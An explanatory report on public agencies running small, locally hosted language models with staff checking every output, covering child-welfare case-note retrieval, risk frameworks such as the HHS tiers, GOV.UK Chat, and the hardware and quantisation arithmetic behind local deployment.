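# Human Verification and Locally Hosted Small Language Models in Public Services

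## What are locally hosted small language models and human verification?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to an instruction. Some public agencies and charities run small language models on machines they control, and have a trained member of staff check each output before it affects anyone. Staff use the models to find information in long records, answer questions about policy and write first drafts. These organizations hope to get that help without sending confidential files to an outside company or letting software decide what happens to people.

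A hypothetical child welfare caseworker has inherited a family with a typical file from a colleague. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 73 case notes per family across 720 families at one large Canadian agency. The notes record visits, phone calls, and emails with doctors and lawyers. Most of the families also had a service plan, which sets out what the family will work on and which the agency reviews every six months. One plan, as paraphrased in the paper, asked a parent to acquire "effective methods for controlling his anger". The caseworker has a plan review on Thursday and wants to know how the father has got on.

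She types her question into a search page that runs on the agency's own server. The software picks out the notes closest in meaning to the question and passes them, with the question, to a small language model. The model writes a short answer with the date of the relevant note beside each statement. Finding passages in approved documents and giving them to the model is called retrieval, and it is meant to let readers trace the answer to a source. The answer on her screen reads, "The father attended four sessions of an anger management course in January and February. He completed the course in March."

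She opens the notes. They record the four sessions, but the March note says only that the father had booked the last one, and no later note mentions it. The notes therefore don't support the model's sentence. Researchers call this a hallucination, though "invented content" is plainer. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a test of 39 models on German public-administration tasks, defines it as content that is plausible but unsupported. This example is easy to miss because most people who book the last session of a course do go on to finish it.

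Before writing the review, the caseworker deletes the second sentence, rings the course provider and learns that the father missed the session because his shifts changed. Deciding how much a missed session matters, given everything else she knows about the family, takes professional judgement. This is the trained interpretation of a client's circumstances where rules and records do not settle what to do. Case notes often require such judgement. Qi, Perron and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance*, give the example of a note that mentions the "mother's boyfriend", who may protect the child or may be a sign of domestic violence.

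If she had pasted both sentences into the review, the error would have entered the file, and files are kept for a long time. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), a study of how algorithms allocate scarce services, points out that child welfare notes can serve as evidence in legal proceedings. Accepting a wrong output is called over-reliance, or automation bias. She would have made the opposite mistake, under-reliance, if she had distrusted the whole answer and thrown out the four real sessions along with the invented completion. The residual error is the share of outputs that are still wrong after a person has checked them, and it is the error rate that affects clients.

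Probation staff in England and Wales use a similar system. The Ministry of Justice's *nDelius Contact Log Semantic Search* describes a tool that scores every entry in one person's contact log by how close its meaning is to a search term, then lists the entries above a threshold. The practitioner reads them and decides which are relevant. In March 2025, about 1,000 people used it each day. Its model runs inside the ministry's own infrastructure and only converts text into numbers for comparison. Because it doesn't generate text, it cannot invent a passage. It can miss relevant entries, but staff can still go through the log by hand.

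In their own experiment, Moon and colleagues ran a model offline, because the data were so sensitive, and asked it whether each note showed progress on an item in the family's plan. One of the researchers then read 6,031 notes to score the answers, consulting colleagues at the agency on the ambiguous ones. All the families had already left the service, so this check measured the model's accuracy but did not protect anyone from its errors.

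### Small, open-weight and local

A small language model has up to roughly ten billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The parameter count largely determines how much memory a model needs, and a model this small can run on one workstation or a good laptop. The model in the Canadian study, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, has 8 billion parameters and takes up 4.9 gigabytes.

That boundary is a convention, and others draw it elsewhere. Dalerci and colleagues put it at about 20 billion parameters. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) cites one survey that goes up to roughly 30 billion and another that stops at 5 billion, then adds its own "tiny" class below 3 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues against any fixed number, since hardware improves and a model once considered large may now count as small. It instead defines a small model as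 one that runs on an ordinary consumer device. This is sensible, but it makes studies from different years hard to compare. Parameter counts for commercial models are also often guesses. Perron, Goldkind and colleagues (2025), in *Human services organizations and the responsible integration of AI*, put OpenAI's GPT-4o at 1.76 trillion parameters, while Dalerci and colleagues estimate 440 billion.

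A model's size is separate from whether anyone can download it and where it runs. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, also called weights, anyone can download and run. Local hosting means running a model on hardware the organisation controls, so client data need not go to an outside AI provider.

Writers on social work often merge the three. Perron and colleagues refer to smaller models as "local" or "open-source", and Qi and colleagues state that they use "small" and "local" interchangeably. This is understandable in Qi's case, because her Michigan lab may not send its 1.3 million child welfare documents to an outside provider, and its hardware is a single office computer, disconnected from the internet. "Small is what makes local possible," she says in MIDAS's *Small, Local, and Agentic*. But the lab also runs a 27-billion-parameter model locally, which is not small by most of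 the definitions above.

Each property turns up without the other two:

- **Small only.** OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini is a closed model that customers reach through the company's commercial service. Dalerci and colleagues estimate its size at 8 to 28 billion parameters, so even "small" is uncertain here.
- **Open-weight only.** Mistral Large 3 is free to download but has 675 billion parameters. Dalerci and colleagues used commercial services to reach models that were too big for their own set-up.
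- **Local only.** SSC-ICT, an IT provider for Dutch ministries, runs a chat assistant on its own cluster of processors. According to SSC-ICT's *Overzicht vlam.ai* (2025), the model was Mistral Medium 3.1, which appears to be a commercial product that Mistral licenses and does not offer for download. Eight ministries with about 26,500 civil servants signed up for the 2026 launch, as Digital Government's *Government departments opt for secure SSC-ICT AI chatbot* (2025) reports.

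It is also common for a model to have only two of the three properties of being small, open-weight and locally hosted. The Dutch Ministry of Defence runs OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on internal infrastructure with no internet connection. That model is open-weight and local, but it has 117 billion parameters. Dalerci and colleagues tested a small open-weight model, the same Llama 3.1 8B as in the Canadian study, but ran it on virtual machines in a cloud. Some systems use models of different sizes. The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt hosts a 31-billion-parameter model to write text and a 0.6-billion-parameter one to find the passages it works from, according to DCC-BS's *Hosted Models & AI APIs*.

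The distinction matters because each property has a different benefit. Small size reduces equipment costs. Open weights let an agency keep a version it has tested for as long as it likes. Only local hosting keeps client data away from an outside AI provider, so an agency that uses a small open-weight model on someone else's service doesn't have that protection. Open-weight models are also less open than open-source ones. TNO's *Open and European language models* treats the two as separate levels of openness, and a developer can publish a model's parameters while keeping its training data private.

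The term "local" can be ambiguous. Essex County Council, which worked with Microsoft on a tool for summarising reports about people in care, described its model as running on a "local UK-based server", which specifies the country but not who controls the server. In GovTech's *Using Secure Small Language Models to Navigate Big Data Sets*, Florida revenue official Raj Prahast Maheswarapu recommends running small models on "agency-controlled hardware", but he includes approved government clouds in that category. The Local Government Association's *Using AI to reimagine Children's Social Care* describes a North Yorkshire Council tool that does almost exactly the task in the opening case, searching children's social care files, but runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A social worker using it might not notice the difference. The United Nations University's *Do we need premium AI for every question*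 describes a document assistant that offers both local and cloud models, so whether a question stays in the building depends on which model the user selects.

### Verification, supervision and appeal

Human verification means that a named person checks an AI output, and can correct or reject it, before it affects a client. The person is named because, if nobody in particular is responsible, each reader can assume that someone else has checked. Reading an output without the power to change it does not count as verification, and neither does checking a letter after it has been sent, when any error can only be repaired.

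The phrases "human oversight" and "a human in the loop", which agencies also use, can cover two weaker arrangements: general supervision of a system and auditing a sample of its outputs. The Ministry of Justice, for example, monitors its probation search tool and formally reviews the model every twelve months, partly to check whether the language in the notes has drifted from what the model handles well. Such a review may show that searches have been getting worse, but it comes too late for a practitioner who has already missed an entry about a threat. Auditing a sample, which Perron and colleagues recommend as one safeguard, has the same limit because the outputs outside the sample go unread.

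The other is a right of appeal, which starts only after a decision and usually relies on the client to notice that something is wrong. An appeal would not have worked in the opening case, because the invented sentence favoured the father, who had no reason to complain, and put his children at risk. The probation tool's public record has separate entries for human review, maintenance and appeals, and the ministry entered "N/A" under appeals. That is defensible for a search tool that makes no decisions, but it leaves the practitioner's own reading as the only check on any single search.

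Some systems send only doubtful cases to a person, which also falls short of verification because the person never sees the wrong answers that the software rates as sound. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to predict whether their own answers were correct, so that the software could withhold doubtful answers and pass those questions to a human. It tested the method on medical exam and reasoning questions, using hardware that an organisation could own, and no professional checked the answers. The method reduces the number of wrong answers that get through without human review.

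### Who checks, for whom, and why agencies are interested

The professional is the trained person who serves the client, and the client is whoever receives the service or is affected by the decision. In social work these are the caseworker and the family. In benefits work the professional may be a charity adviser who helps someone claim or an agency caseworker who rules on the claim, and a wrong answer about eligibility from either can cost the claimant money. In hospitals the professionals include clinicians and medical social workers. *MedSWFlow* (2026) lists discharge planning, financial assistance and crisis intervention among the social workers' tasks. Around the courts the professionals include lawyers, clerks and probation practitioners, though "client" is an awkward word for a person on probation who did not ask for the service. Professionals also work in bodies that rule on disputes,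 such as Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner. Staff there search the office's past decisions with a tool that links each result to the original so that they can check it, according to Apolitical's *How the Information and Privacy Commissioner's Office built a decisions assistant*.

Confidentiality is the main reason these agencies look at local models. Qi and colleagues write that federal and state rules in the United States generally keep confidential case records out of public AI services. A special contract with a cloud provider can solve this problem, but it requires legal review, an IT team and money to pay for each query, and Alkiek and colleagues note that many organisations cannot supply these.

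Public services are also short of money and staff. CYP Now's *AI in children's services key policy developments* reports a survey of English councils in which 64% named lack of funding as a barrier to using AI. Dalerci and colleagues cite a forecast that more than a million of Germany's 5.4 million public employees will retire by 2030. Schwartz's *Using AI to Improve Child Welfare* draws on an American roundtable where child welfare leaders wanted less paperwork and quicker access to case information.

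Human verification is meant to address a different worry, that decisions about people will gradually pass from trained staff to software. Perron and colleagues, who favour local models, share this worry and would rule out any system that places a child, settles a benefits claim or makes a diagnosis without meaningful human oversight.

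## Which public-service tasks can be given to such a system?

Perron and colleagues wrote for managers in human services, a field where many people reject AI outright. They argue that AI is too broad to accept or reject as a whole. They find that each of four common objections is serious for some uses and minor for others, and conclude that an agency should judge each task separately.

The objection they consider most fundamental is that software will displace professional judgement. They agree that a person should make every practice decision, and note that child welfare agencies increasingly offer their workers predictive tools. But they see less danger in a retrieval tool for questions about agency policy, because the professional can check each answer against its source. Experiments are needed to find out whether professionals will do so.

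On energy, they reply that very large models use the most, and that a small model on an office computer uses far less. They define bias as a model performing differently, or making systematically different recommendations, for different demographic groups. Their examples are language models that gave race-based medical advice and facial recognition that makes more errors with Black people. They expect less bias when a model only sorts, extracts or summarizes existing text.

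The remaining concern is harm to the workers who label training data. Some of them have to look at violence and abuse, and many report anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress. Perron and colleagues point to Microsoft's Phi-3 models, which were trained on textbook-style material that larger models had generated, so nobody had to label disturbing content.

This last reply is weak because labelling harm depends on how a developer trained the model, not on whether an agency uses it to index a manual or to assess a family. The lab's own note-sorting runs on Meta's Llama, and the paper makes no claim about how Meta labelled its data. Human labellers may also have helped train the larger models that generated training text for Phi-3. Energy use depends at least as much on the model as on the task. Of these concerns, only judgement and bias clearly vary with the use.

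### Three dimensions of risk

Perron and colleagues judge a task's risk by how sensitive the data are, how closely a professional can oversee the output, and how soon and how badly an error could affect the client. They rate treatment planning, risk scores that guide intervention, and AI therapy without real professional oversight as high risk. They rule out automating placements, benefit decisions or diagnoses without meaningful human oversight.

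Perron and colleagues list ten groups of mostly administrative tasks towards the low end of risk. Staff might search policies and procedures, classify old case notes for research, clean datasets, find duplicate records, look for gaps in documentation, or turn de-identified cases into training exercises. Nearly every entry requires that someone can verify the output before it has any effect. They still decline to call these tasks "low-stakes", because even classifying documents raises questions about privacy, bias and later effects on services.

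The framework has no scores or thresholds, and it does not define "meaningful". OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the US government's personnel office, offers a usable definition. Under it, AI output generally stops being the main basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. A person's involvement alone is not enough, so a caseworker who only clicks "approve" on a list of recommended denials would fail this test. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) recommends that only someone with appropriate expertise in the patient's needs should refuse or reduce care under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes.

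American governments are meanwhile moving towards higher-risk uses. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) reports that the federal government offered states $6 million to pilot software that predicts a child's risk of abuse or neglect. The Administration for Children and Families has since awarded the money to ten jurisdictions. These tools calculate risk from administrative records and need not involve a language model. Running one on an agency's own server would not make its use less risky. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, an early adopter, has answered criticism of its tool by pointing out that staff make the final decisions. By the hiring guidance's standard, that defence works only if staff examine the evidence behind the score.

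*AI-Powered SNAP Modernization* (2025), from APHSA, the association of US human services agencies, states that policy for SNAP, the main American food benefit, does not allow AI to make decisions. Yet Florida lawmakers have budgeted for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Whether that system would be making decisions depends largely on what happens after it reports that someone is ineligible.

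### The federal tiers and their current status

Perron and colleagues liken their approach to an April 2024 plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for the state, local, tribal and territorial governments that run benefits with the department's money. HHS (2024) sorts uses of AI into three tiers.

| Effect on rights or safety | What puts a use in this tier | Examples |
|---|---|---|
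| Presumed | The AI controls an outcome or influences a human decision | Deciding eligibility; recommending a decision to a caseworker; issuing notices; checking applications for completeness |
| Possible | The AI informs decisions without plainly influencing them | Chatbots that answer staff questions about policy; chatbots for the public |
| Unlikely | The AI has no direct influence on outcomes | Search that leads staff to a section of the manual; first drafts; summaries of case files |

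The top tier covers more uses than Perron and colleagues rule out. A tool that recommends a decision for a caseworker to review belongs there, as does one that decides by itself. HHS accepts that good human review lowers the risk, but warns that people may trust an AI-written draft too much and that review can become a "rubber stamp". Among other measures, it suggests training staff to calculate benefits by hand so that they can recognise a wrong figure from the software.

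HHS never made these recommendations mandatory. On 20 January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had required the plan (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*). In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) replaced the memorandum on which HHS had based its top tier. HHS does not appear to have withdrawn the plan itself, and its original announcement (HHS, 2024) was still online in November 2025. But HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), which covers the department's own use of AI, does not mention the tiers. APHSA also left them out of its 2025 list of risk frameworks, which it says is incomplete. States can still use the tiers as a voluntary checklist.

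The replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), has a single category, "high-impact" AI, for systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects, including decisions about federal benefits. The memorandum applies to federal agencies, but states and counties do most American casework. Its threshold is also higher than that of the 2024 plan, which covered systems that only influenced a decision. A case summary would rarely be a principal basis for a decision, although OMB acknowledges elsewhere that risks arise even when AI "merely informs" one. FedScoop found that HHS had marked just two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact. It is unclear whether HHS misclassified any, but a category that covers so few uses gives a caseworker's manager little guidance on the rest.

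### A manual, a letter and a child's file

Indexing a policy manual is the easy case because the manual contains no client data, a caseworker can open the cited page in seconds, and a wrong result harms a client only if the caseworker acts on it. HHS puts search software that takes staff to the right section in its lowest tier, but it puts a chatbot that answers their questions in its own words in the middle tier, because the chatbot's mistakes could lead staff to give clients wrong information. A chatbot can stay in the lowest tier if it directs caseworkers to the relevant section and they have to cross-check the manual before proceeding, but that rating depends on whether busy caseworkers follow the instruction.

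A letter to a client is harder to classify because HHS lists first drafts in its lowest tier and issuing notices in its highest. The data include a name, an address and often an income. Oversight is unusually good because the caseworker knows the case and can read a one-page letter in full. The effect on the client varies, so the caseworker can quickly check the date in a letter that moves an appointment, but must make sure the amount, the reason and the appeal deadline are right in one that stops a benefit.

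Perron and colleagues' framework would probably allow both letters, provided that the caseworker verifies them. It is less helpful for distinguishing between wording a decision and making one. The model is only drafting if the caseworker has already decided and gives it her reasons. But if she asks it to work out why the claim fails, it supplies the grounds for the decision, and the task is close to automated eligibility decisions.

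The three dimensions don't clearly establish whether such a system should summarise child-protection files. The data is extremely sensitive, though local hosting removes some of that risk. The effect on the child may be grave, but it is indirect because a summary is not itself a decision. Oversight is difficult because a caseworker can check each sentence against the notes but can find omissions only by reading the file, which removes most of the need for a summary.

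HHS puts such summaries in its lowest tier, as "a starting point" for someone who will then read the details. That tier is reasonable for a caseworker who does so, but much too low for one who has ten minutes before a home visit and reads only the summary. Perron and colleagues say in general terms that AI can help summarise information, but their task list doesn't include summarising a current client's file. The closest entry is highlighting relevant passages in long documents while the professional does the interpreting. Highlighting seems the better use because the caseworker still reads the original notes, although she may skip whatever the software did not highlight.

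### Are sorting, extracting and summarising safer?

Much of the case for the low-risk tasks rests on Perron and colleagues' claim that classification, extraction and summarisation are "less susceptible to bias and fabrication" than creative writing, because the model works on existing content. They add that staff can judge the results by clear criteria: whether a label agrees with expert judgement, whether an extracted fact matches the source, and whether a summary captures the key points. They cite no study for the claim, and it is more convincing for some of these tasks than for others.

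The case for using such a system is most convincing for extracting information from documents. If software copies a monthly income from a form, anyone can compare the two figures. This check will catch a wrong number, but not a second job that the software overlooked. Even small errors can harm clients. Axios reports that people can be removed from programmes they qualify for when their income figures differ slightly between aid applications.

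A classifier picks from a fixed set of labels, so it cannot invent an event, but a wrong label is easy to miss. Suppose the software files a neighbour's report of shouting under "housing". A caseworker who later searches for domestic violence won't find the note, and nothing on her screen shows that it is missing. OMB recognises this sort of risk, where a system performs a background task or "silently declines to take an action". Expert judgement is also an imperfect standard for checking labels, since two experienced social workers may label a note about the "mother's boyfriend" differently.

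How much a wrong label matters depends on how the agency uses it. It changes a count of families with housing problems by one, but in a family's own file it may hide the most important note. Perron and colleagues intend the labels for analyzing old notes for research and planning, and they accept checking a sample for that purpose. If the agency later used the same labels to guide current casework, checking a sample would no longer be enough.

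Summaries fit the claim least well, because the model has to write new sentences. In the opening case, the model was working from existing notes and still invented the detail that the father had completed his course. There is also no objective list of "key points" in a child's file, and choosing them is part of the professional's job.

Existing text can also carry bias. HHS gives the example of racial bias in past child welfare placements, which a decision tool trained on those records would probably repeat. Even an accurate summary could repeat an earlier worker's hostile description of a parent without the surrounding context. The model may also make more mistakes on notes about some groups than about others, which an overall accuracy figure would not show. For this reason, Perron and colleagues recommend test data that represent every client population. Until an agency has run such a test,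 it doesn't know how biased the model's sorting and summarising are.

### GOV.UK Chat, with no professional in between

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, directly answers the public's questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services. It runs in the cloud, on Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock service. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked roughly 26,000 questions. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, and accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. The system now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to those answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9% get a flawed one and 12% get none.

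An answer is scored as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers scored as inaccurate dealt with part of the question. But an omission can do as much harm as an error. Someone who asks about a benefit and isn't told about its savings limit has no reason to suspect that anything is missing, whereas a benefits adviser reading the same answer might notice.

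Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the system draws only on published GOV.UK guidance, and that the team excludes any content with personally identifiable information. A routing step separates answerable questions from greetings and requests for advice. One filter then blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes, and another checks its answer. During the pilots, these safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to trick the system into a harmful or inappropriate reply. Where the guidance covers only part of a question, the system gives a partial answer and directs the user to the most relevant page. Specialists study the conversation logs, and automated monitoring flags possible problems for a person to review.

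Nobody reads an answer before the user does, so none of this is human verification. The app links to its sources and encourages users to double-check, which leaves the checking to the people least likely to know the rules. The task is close to searching a policy manual, the easiest of the three tasks above, and the material is just as public, but it is riskier without a professional. HHS put public chatbots in its middle tier partly because the chatbots could lead eligible people to believe they are ineligible.

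The team also tested open-source models but chose Claude because it was accurate and acceptably fast. That choice is easier to defend for published guidance than it would be for case files, although users may still type in personal details. Some users wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, which the service does not offer.

Governments are expanding these services anyway. Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) now lists Chat in the app. In September 2026 the United States launched America.gov, with Google as a technology partner. According to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026), the chatbot answers questions about benefits and eligibility using more than 29,000 official sources but cannot yet file applications.

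The 13 current or recent SNAP recipients in APHSA's focus groups generally thought a chatbot could help with very straightforward cases but doubted it could handle complicated ones. They wanted a way to opt out. But participants in one group thought a chatbot might treat them with more dignity than a human representative would.

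## How does a locally hosted system work, and who runs it?

The caseworker in the opening case sees a search box and, some seconds later, two sentences with dates beside them. The language model is only one of the programs that run before the sentences appear. Ordinary software keeps other families' files off her screen and links each sentence to a note. Somebody has to install, update and repair this software, and that may be the caseworker herself, her agency's IT department or a central government office.

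### From the question to the log

She signs in with her usual work account, and the system looks up which families she works with. It must do this before it searches, because a model may repeat anything in the text it receives, even when instructed not to. In GovTech, Maheswarapu, the Florida revenue official, recommends a "control layer" between the user and the model, with fixed rules about which records the model may receive, which questions staff may ask and which details must stay masked.

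When a new note enters the file, software splits it into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, and an embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a caseworker asks a question, the system converts it in the same way and compares it with every passage, usually by cosine similarity. For two lists **a** and **b** this is **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when they have nothing in common. The system passes the best few matches, say eight, to the language model. If the March note about the father's booking ranks ninth, the model never receives it, and the caseworker sees no sign on the screen that it was left out.

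The software then assembles the prompt, the full text sent to the model. It contains standing instructions (answer only from these notes, give the date of each, say so if they don't settle the question), the eight passages and the question itself. The model splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. No step in that loop checks a finished sentence against the notes. After text about four sessions of a course, "he completed the course" is a likely continuation even if he didn't.

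Next, the software turns the dates in the answer into links. A link proves that the March note exists, but the note may not support the sentence.

Systems differ most in what happens after the model produces a draft. Software built for casework can hold the draft in a review queue, outside the client's record, until a named person approves, edits or rejects it. General-purpose chat assistants usually have no queue, so the user copies what she likes from the answer, and whether anyone verifies it depends on her habits.

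Finally, the system logs the user, the time, the retrieved passages, the model version, the answer and any changes the reviewer made. If the invented sentence about the course turns up in a court report two years later, the agency can use a full log to work out whether the search missed a note or the model invented something, and who approved the text. The log also contains a second copy of confidential case material, so it needs as much protection as the case file.

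### Memory and quantisation

Whether a model fits on a particular machine depends mostly on the model's size. Its size in bytes is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used for each one, divided by eight. Developers usually publish small models at 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes (GB). At 4 bits, it needs 4 GB. For a given number of bits per parameter, the requirement grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

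| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| Basel-Stadt's text model | 31 billion | 62 GB | 31 GB | 15.5 GB |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 billion | 234 GB | 117 GB | 58.5 GB |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 1,350 GB | 675 GB | 337.5 GB |

Storing parameters with fewer bits is called quantisation. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, and four bits only 16. In a simple version, the software takes a block of 32 parameters, finds the range they cover and rounds each to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels. If the block runs from −0.8 to 0.7, the levels are 0.1 apart, and a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2. The file then holds a 4-bit level for each parameter and a scaling factor for the block. Many formats also keep the most sensitive parameters at higher precision. The scaling factors and higher-precision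 parameters explain why the Llama model in the Canadian child welfare study took up 4.9 GB, or about 4.9 bits per parameter, rather than 4 GB.

Each rounding error is tiny, but there are billions of them, and together they sometimes change which token comes out as most likely. As a rule of thumb, going from 16 bits to 8 makes little measurable difference to quality, going to 4 lowers it somewhat more, and below 4 it drops quickly. Losses can be larger than average on some tasks, such as those involving figures, long documents or less common languages. A published score for the 16-bit version therefore may not hold for the 4-bit file on an agency's machine, so the agency should test the file it runs. Quantisation is still usually worthwhile, because the same 16 GB can hold an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits or a 31-billion-parameter one at 4 bits, and the bigger model will normally do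 better.

The model also needs working memory to store intermediate results for every token in the prompt and the answer, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and in each it stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per token, normally at two bytes a number. That makes 131,072 bytes per token, or about 1 GB for a prompt of 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 English words). If the 73 notes in an average Canadian file came to 300 tokens each, putting all of them in the prompt would take almost 3 GB, which is manageable for one user but becomes a problem when twenty caseworkers do it at once.

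### Serving one user or many

A downloaded model is a file that needs other software to run it. *Looking at local AI models*, a post by Nava, an American company that builds digital services for governments, describes one such program, Ollama, as "a local API server for open models". Ollama fetches the model, loads it into memory and lets other programs on the machine send the model text and get text back. Another program, vLLM, does the same basic job for servers with many users.

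The two suit different situations because of how a model generates text. The processor has to read almost all the model's parameters from memory for each token it produces. On a machine that reads 250 GB per second, a 5 GB model can produce at most 50 tokens a second, and a 16 GB model about 16. Either is fast enough for one reader. If ten people share the 5 GB model, each gets at most five tokens a second or has to wait their turn.

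vLLM gets around this by grouping requests. It reads the parameters once and uses them to calculate the next token for all ten people. It also hands out working memory in small blocks as each answer grows, so that it needn't reserve the maximum for everyone. But ten users still need ten lots of working memory and ten times as much calculation. This is why shared servers use large graphics processors (GPUs), which combine fast memory with thousands of small units that calculate in parallel.

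Maheswarapu estimates that one GPU server running a model of 7 to 14 billion parameters can support five to ten auditors at once, with each answer taking under 30 seconds. That could cover a fairly large office. A caseworker who asks 20 questions a day, at 30 seconds each, uses one place on the server for ten minutes of an eight-hour day, so ten places could in theory serve 480 caseworkers. The real figure would be much lower because many people ask questions at the same times, such as before court deadlines and on Monday mornings.

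### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

An agency can adapt a model to its work in several ways, which solve different problems. Prompting changes only the model's instructions. If managers want every answer to follow the agency's plan-review template, someone can add the template to the standing instructions in an afternoon. Retrieval supplies documents for the model to work from, so when a benefit rate changes, staff replace the old policy document and the next answer can use and link to the new one.

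Fine-tuning means training the model further on the agency's own examples, which changes how it responds even when the prompt stays the same. It makes most sense for a narrow, repetitive task, such as sorting 50,000 old notes into twelve categories that only this agency uses. It is a poor way to teach facts that change, because the model cannot cite where it learned something and someone must retrain it after each revision. Fine-tuning on case notes also bypasses the permission check, since details from one family's file could appear in an answer to any member of staff.

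A modest GPU can fine-tune a small model. Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, froze the original parameters in 4-bit form and trained a small addition to them. The adapted layer replaces its original table of parameters, *W*, with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are much thinner tables. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%.

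Cersosimo tested this on multiple-choice questions about tasks such as extracting email addresses and labelling messages as urgent. Software scored the answers, and no professional was involved. On 108 questions held back from training, the best 3-billion-parameter model gained about 27 percentage points and the smallest model, with 135 million parameters, gained under 6. The larger gain probably overstates how well the method works, because the full set of 1,085 questions contained only 158 distinct question stems, so most of the test questions must have closely resembled ones the model had trained on. An agency whose incoming forms all look alike might see a similar improvement, but case notes vary much more.

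### A staff laptop

The simplest arrangement puts everything on one person's computer. In June 2025 a developer at Nava began building prototypes on a MacBook with 24 GB of memory. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about a fifth of that memory at 4 bits and would take two thirds at 16 bits, not counting the operating system and open documents. The developer connected Ollama to n8n, a tool for building automated workflows without writing code, and made an email drafter, a summariser for channels on the messaging service Slack, a document search with retrieval and an offline plain-language checker.

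Nava promises that "nothing leaves your machine", which is true of the model's processing. The Slack summariser is an odd example of this because Slack, a cloud service, already holds the messages. The developer found that a well-prompted local model did quite well at summarising, extracting and classifying, but presents this as an anecdote and calls the prototypes "quick experiments, not production tools". It was still unclear whether the set-up would work on an office server.

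When the system runs on a laptop, its user also does the IT work of choosing the model, updating it and deciding what to record. A colleague who takes over the user's cases gets neither the model nor the records. This arrangement suits a single analyst with a fixed set of documents, as in the Michigan lab with its disconnected office computer, better than a team of caseworkers who share files.

Locally hosted models can also run on phones and tablets in clients' homes. Razavi-Nemtollahi's *Beyond the cloud* describes a six-week experiment at the British supplier Zaizi with small models for officers who help rural households in Wales complete national surveys. Mobile coverage is poor there, so online translation often isn't practical, and bilingual officers are hard to recruit. Zaizi publishes no accuracy figures, but reports that its main difficulties were finding good language data, covering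 regional dialects and getting experts to validate the output. Validation would remain difficult in the field, because an officer who needs the device to translate Welsh cannot tell whether the translation is right.

### An agency server

A server in the agency's own data centre can apply one set of permissions, keep one log and give everyone the same tested model. Maheswarapu's design for auditors is typical. He suggests starting with one table of records and two or three users for a month or two, then moving to full use within about six months. He names no agency that has adopted the design.

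Some agencies run their own locally hosted systems, including the Ministry of Justice, with its probation search tool, and the canton of Basel-Stadt. Such systems need staff who can maintain a GPU server, install security updates and rerun the accuracy tests whenever the model changes. Nava's developer also warns that fine-tuning and tracking model versions become real work once a system has more than one user.

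An agency can also have its own system on someone else's machines. Outscale's *How French Customs Deployed a Sovereign AI for 17,800 Agents* describes an assistant that answers customs officers' questions about regulations on their phones. Outscale, a French cloud company, hosts the assistant on infrastructure with SecNumCloud status, the French state's security qualification for cloud providers. Customs uses open-source technology and doesn't send officers' questions to American providers, but it doesn't control the hardware, so this is not local hosting in the sense used here. The word French officials prefer, "sovereign", concerns which country's companies and laws control a system, so it can apply to a rented cloud.

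### A platform shared across government

France has gone furthest in trying to build one system for many administrations. An engineer at DINUM, the central government's digital directorate, wrote the first lines of code for an assistant called Albert in June 2023, according to a prime minister's speech published by Matignon. In the speech, the prime minister predicted that Albert would revolutionise public services. DINUM launched the assistant in December 2023.

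Albert's first intended users, advisers at France Services, were similar to the professionals in this report. France Services is a network of local offices where people get help with benefits, taxes and other paperwork. In an early press release, DINUM promised that volunteer advisers would get Albert "in the coming months", with personalised answers and visible sources. Etalab's *France services backend* (2024), the published code, describes a conversational agent that uses official French sources to answer questions from administrative staff. An adviser would read the answer before the client heard it, unlike with GOV.UK Chat.

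Developers were still updating the assistant's code in October 2024, but it is unclear how many advisers used it, how often it was right or whether they caught its mistakes. The name now refers to a different service. DINUM's *Albert API* describes a gateway that gives other government software access to a range of open-weight and proprietary models, and doesn't mention the advisers. A ministry's programmers can connect their own application to the gateway for text generation, document search or text recognition without running a model themselves. More than 70 public projects use it, and it handles over 100,000 requests a week.

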